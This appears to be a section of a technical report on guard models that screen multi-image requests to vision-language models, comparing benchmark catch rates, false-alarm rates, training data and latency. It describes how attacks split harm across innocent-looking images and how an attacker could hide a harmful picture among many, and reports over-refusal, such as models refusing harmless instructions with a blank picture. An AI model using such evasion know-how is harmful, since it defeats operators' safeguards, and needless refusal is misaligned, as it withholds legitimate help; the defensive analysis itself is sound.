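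DefenSee, the defence that transcribes variants of an image into text, also takes one image. It adds the transcripts to the user's question and has the protected model decide whether to answer. On a benchmark of harmful requests, Wang and colleagues report that the average attack success rate fell from 47% to 1.4% on MiniGPT-4 and from 41% to 0.08% on a LLaVA model. But with the defence, the two models also refused 12% and 14% of the 218 ordinary questions in MM-Vet.

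Neither system relates one image to another. An operator could run CrossGuard on each of five images with the text, but this would still screen each image separately, so it would pass both dangerous lunches.

*Protect* (2025) describes Llama Guard 4 as a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters that accepts text and multiple images. Two research teams have tested it on sets of images whose harm comes from their combination.

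Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, used picture stories of two to five panels from image generators. There were 969 hateful stories, and 990 harmless ones with nearly the same scenes and characters, so a guard could not succeed just by recognising the subject. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, covered seven kinds of harm, including fraud, self-harm and regulated goods, with 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets. They also trained a guard of their own, MiShield. In the results below, each model received the pictures of a set separately but in one request:

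| Test | Model | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture stories | Llama Guard 4 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Seven kinds of harm | Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| | MiShield | 92.0% | 9.8% |

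Llama Guard 4 can take several images, but it caught almost none of these sets, perhaps partly because neither test included a user's question. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard, reports that Llama Guard 4 also does poorly on single pictures without text. The two tests therefore don't show that combining images is its main difficulty, or how it would do on pictures sent with a question.

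The general-purpose models did much better, but on the second test, the models that caught more harmful sets also flagged more harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% of the harmful sets but flagged a third of the harmless ones, which is too many for most services. MiShield had the best balance, though it had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of sets as the test used.

A guard that receives the conversation as well as the pictures may do better. Leng and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to monitor sessions in which a user builds a story by asking an image generator for one panel at a time. At every turn, the monitor received all the user's messages so far. It caught 97.3% of hateful stories and flagged two of 110 harmless ones. When the user supplied the first picture, it caught 92.6% of hateful stories and flagged none of the 990 harmless ones. The same model caught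 only 67.5% of the finished stories from their pictures.

Much of that advantage probably comes from the messages, which describe each panel. The text in an attack on a vision-language model may contain very little information, so an operator shouldn't expect the same improvement. The result still suggests that a guard should receive earlier messages as well as earlier images.

Describing images in text can also help when there are no messages. Leng and colleagues had a model describe the finished panels and then judge the story. This method caught 76.6% of hateful stories when the panels were separate images and 80.2% when they were joined into one.

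### Training data with harmless parts

A guard can only learn to relate images if its training examples require it. If every harmful example contains a weapon, the guard can score well by looking for weapons. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a crude shortcut of this kind in models with safety training on single images. Two such models refused 42% and 49% of harmless instructions paired with a plain white picture. They refused the same instructions less often without the picture, so they seem to have learned to treat pictures in general as a reason to refuse.

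Ding and colleagues built a dataset called MIS (Multi-Image Safety) with 4,000 training examples and 2,185 test cases, each of which combines two images with a neutral text. In the 510 hardest test cases, neither image contains anything explicitly harmful. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 65% of these and the open model InternVL2.5-8B to 85%. After training on MIS, InternVL's rate fell to 0.2%.

That near-perfect score comes from test cases made in the same way as the training examples. MSSBench contains situations unfamiliar to the model, and pairs the same question with either a picture that makes it safe or one that makes it unsafe. Training on MIS raised the share of correct responses in MSSBench's unsafe situations from 3% to only 40%. In safe situations, the share fell from 99.67% to 87.67%, so the trained model mishandled about one harmless request in eight.

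These are results for models that answer users, but guards have the same need for examples. Without training examples of harmless image and text combining into harm, CrossGuard missed 60% of the 167 pairs instead of 5%. MiShield's base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, caught 45% of harmful sets before its extra training and 92% after it. (It also flagged more harmless sets, 9.8% instead of 3.8%.)

Harmless examples are as important as harmful ones for training a guard model. The best ones reuse parts of the harmful examples in acceptable combinations, such as peanut noodles with a milk-allergy card. A guard trained only on harmful combinations could learn to block images of noodles or toast regardless of what accompanies them.

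The number of images may also matter. MIS uses two per case and the picture stories use at most five, while the *DMN* attack uses about nineteen. A guard that relates two images well could still miss a connection between images that are far apart in a longer set.

### How false alarms add up

False alarms add up in per-image screening, as they do in detectors for altered images. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures, each independently of the others, a request with ten harmless pictures has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The errors may not be independent, because pictures in one request often resemble each other. If the guard flags either all ten or none, as it might with ten stills from one camera, the per-request rate stays at 2%. If it never wrongly flags more than one picture per request, that rate is 20%. Operators should therefore measure false alarms per request,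 on requests of realistic size.

To keep flagging only 2% of harmless requests when each contains ten independent pictures, the operator would have to flag only about 0.2% of harmless pictures, which would let more harmful ones through. Suppose the guard's scores for harmless pictures follow a normal distribution, and those for harmful pictures follow the same distribution shifted up by three standard deviations. A threshold that flags 2% of harmless pictures then catches 83% of harmful ones, while one that flags 0.2% catches only 55%. So if the same threshold applies however many pictures a request contains, setting it to suit users who send many makes the guard less likely to catch a harmful picture sent alone.

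Joint screening gives one verdict per request, so errors don't accumulate in this way. But a larger request gives the guard more chances to connect unrelated things. Ten images form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Lv and colleagues describe a harmless set of images showing tickets or collectibles, cash changing hands and handwritten records. GPT-5.4 interpreted the set as an illegal transaction, although it was consistent with an exchange between hobbyists. MiShield made similar mistakes on other sets.

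An operator who runs both kinds of screening gets the false alarms of both. If per-image screening wrongly flags 18% of ten-picture requests and joint screening wrongly flags another 2.5%, the first group stays flagged unless the joint result can override the per-image one. Allowing that would reduce false alarms, but it would also let an attacker hide one plainly harmful picture among many innocent ones if joint screening missed it.

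### Context length and delay

Joint screening processes every picture twice, once in the guard and once in the protected model. If the guard had the same patch size as Claude, twenty pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would take up 25,920 patches in its context. A guard with a short context may have to shrink the pictures or leave some out.

Per-image screening also processes every picture, but it needs less attention computation. If each picture has $P$ patches, attention within separate pictures involves about $nP^2$ pairs of patches, while attention over the whole set involves $(nP)^2$, or $n$ times as many. For the twenty pictures, that is 34 million pairs against 672 million. Screening them together increases total computation by much less than a factor of twenty, because the rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches. Separate checks can also run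 in parallel on different machines.

Pasting pictures into one composite is a cheaper way to screen them together, and it also works with guards that accept only one image. However, the loss of detail can be serious. In Lv and colleagues' test, composites reduced the share of harmful sets that GPT-5.4 caught from 75.6% to 58.5% and raised its false alarm rate from 6.3% to 10.1%. With the picture stories, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught almost the same share either way (67.5% and 66.7%), but its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 3.1%. Nineteen pictures in one composite would presumably lose more detail than two to five.

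Most published delays are for single images. CrossGuard takes 0.24 seconds per item on one graphics processor, so twenty images would take about five seconds one after another, or a quarter of a second on twenty processors. DefenSee raised the average response time from 5.15 to 6.68 seconds. It makes at least two transcripts per image, so a request with twenty images would need at least forty. Xu and colleagues do not report the delay from their filter, which calls GPT-5 for every request.

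Long conversations add to the cost. If a user sends one picture per turn and the guard processes the whole history each time, it handles one picture on the first turn, two on the second, and

$$1 + 2 + \dots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

over $T$ turns. Twenty turns mean 210 picture checks instead of 20, unless the guard can store its earlier computations and reuse them.

An operator can avoid some of this overhead by skipping joint screening when a request contains a single image and the conversation has no earlier ones. The protected model can also start generating its answer while the guard is still screening, and the application can withhold that answer until the guard finishes. The user then waits only for the slower of the two, but the operator also pays to generate answers that the guard blocks.
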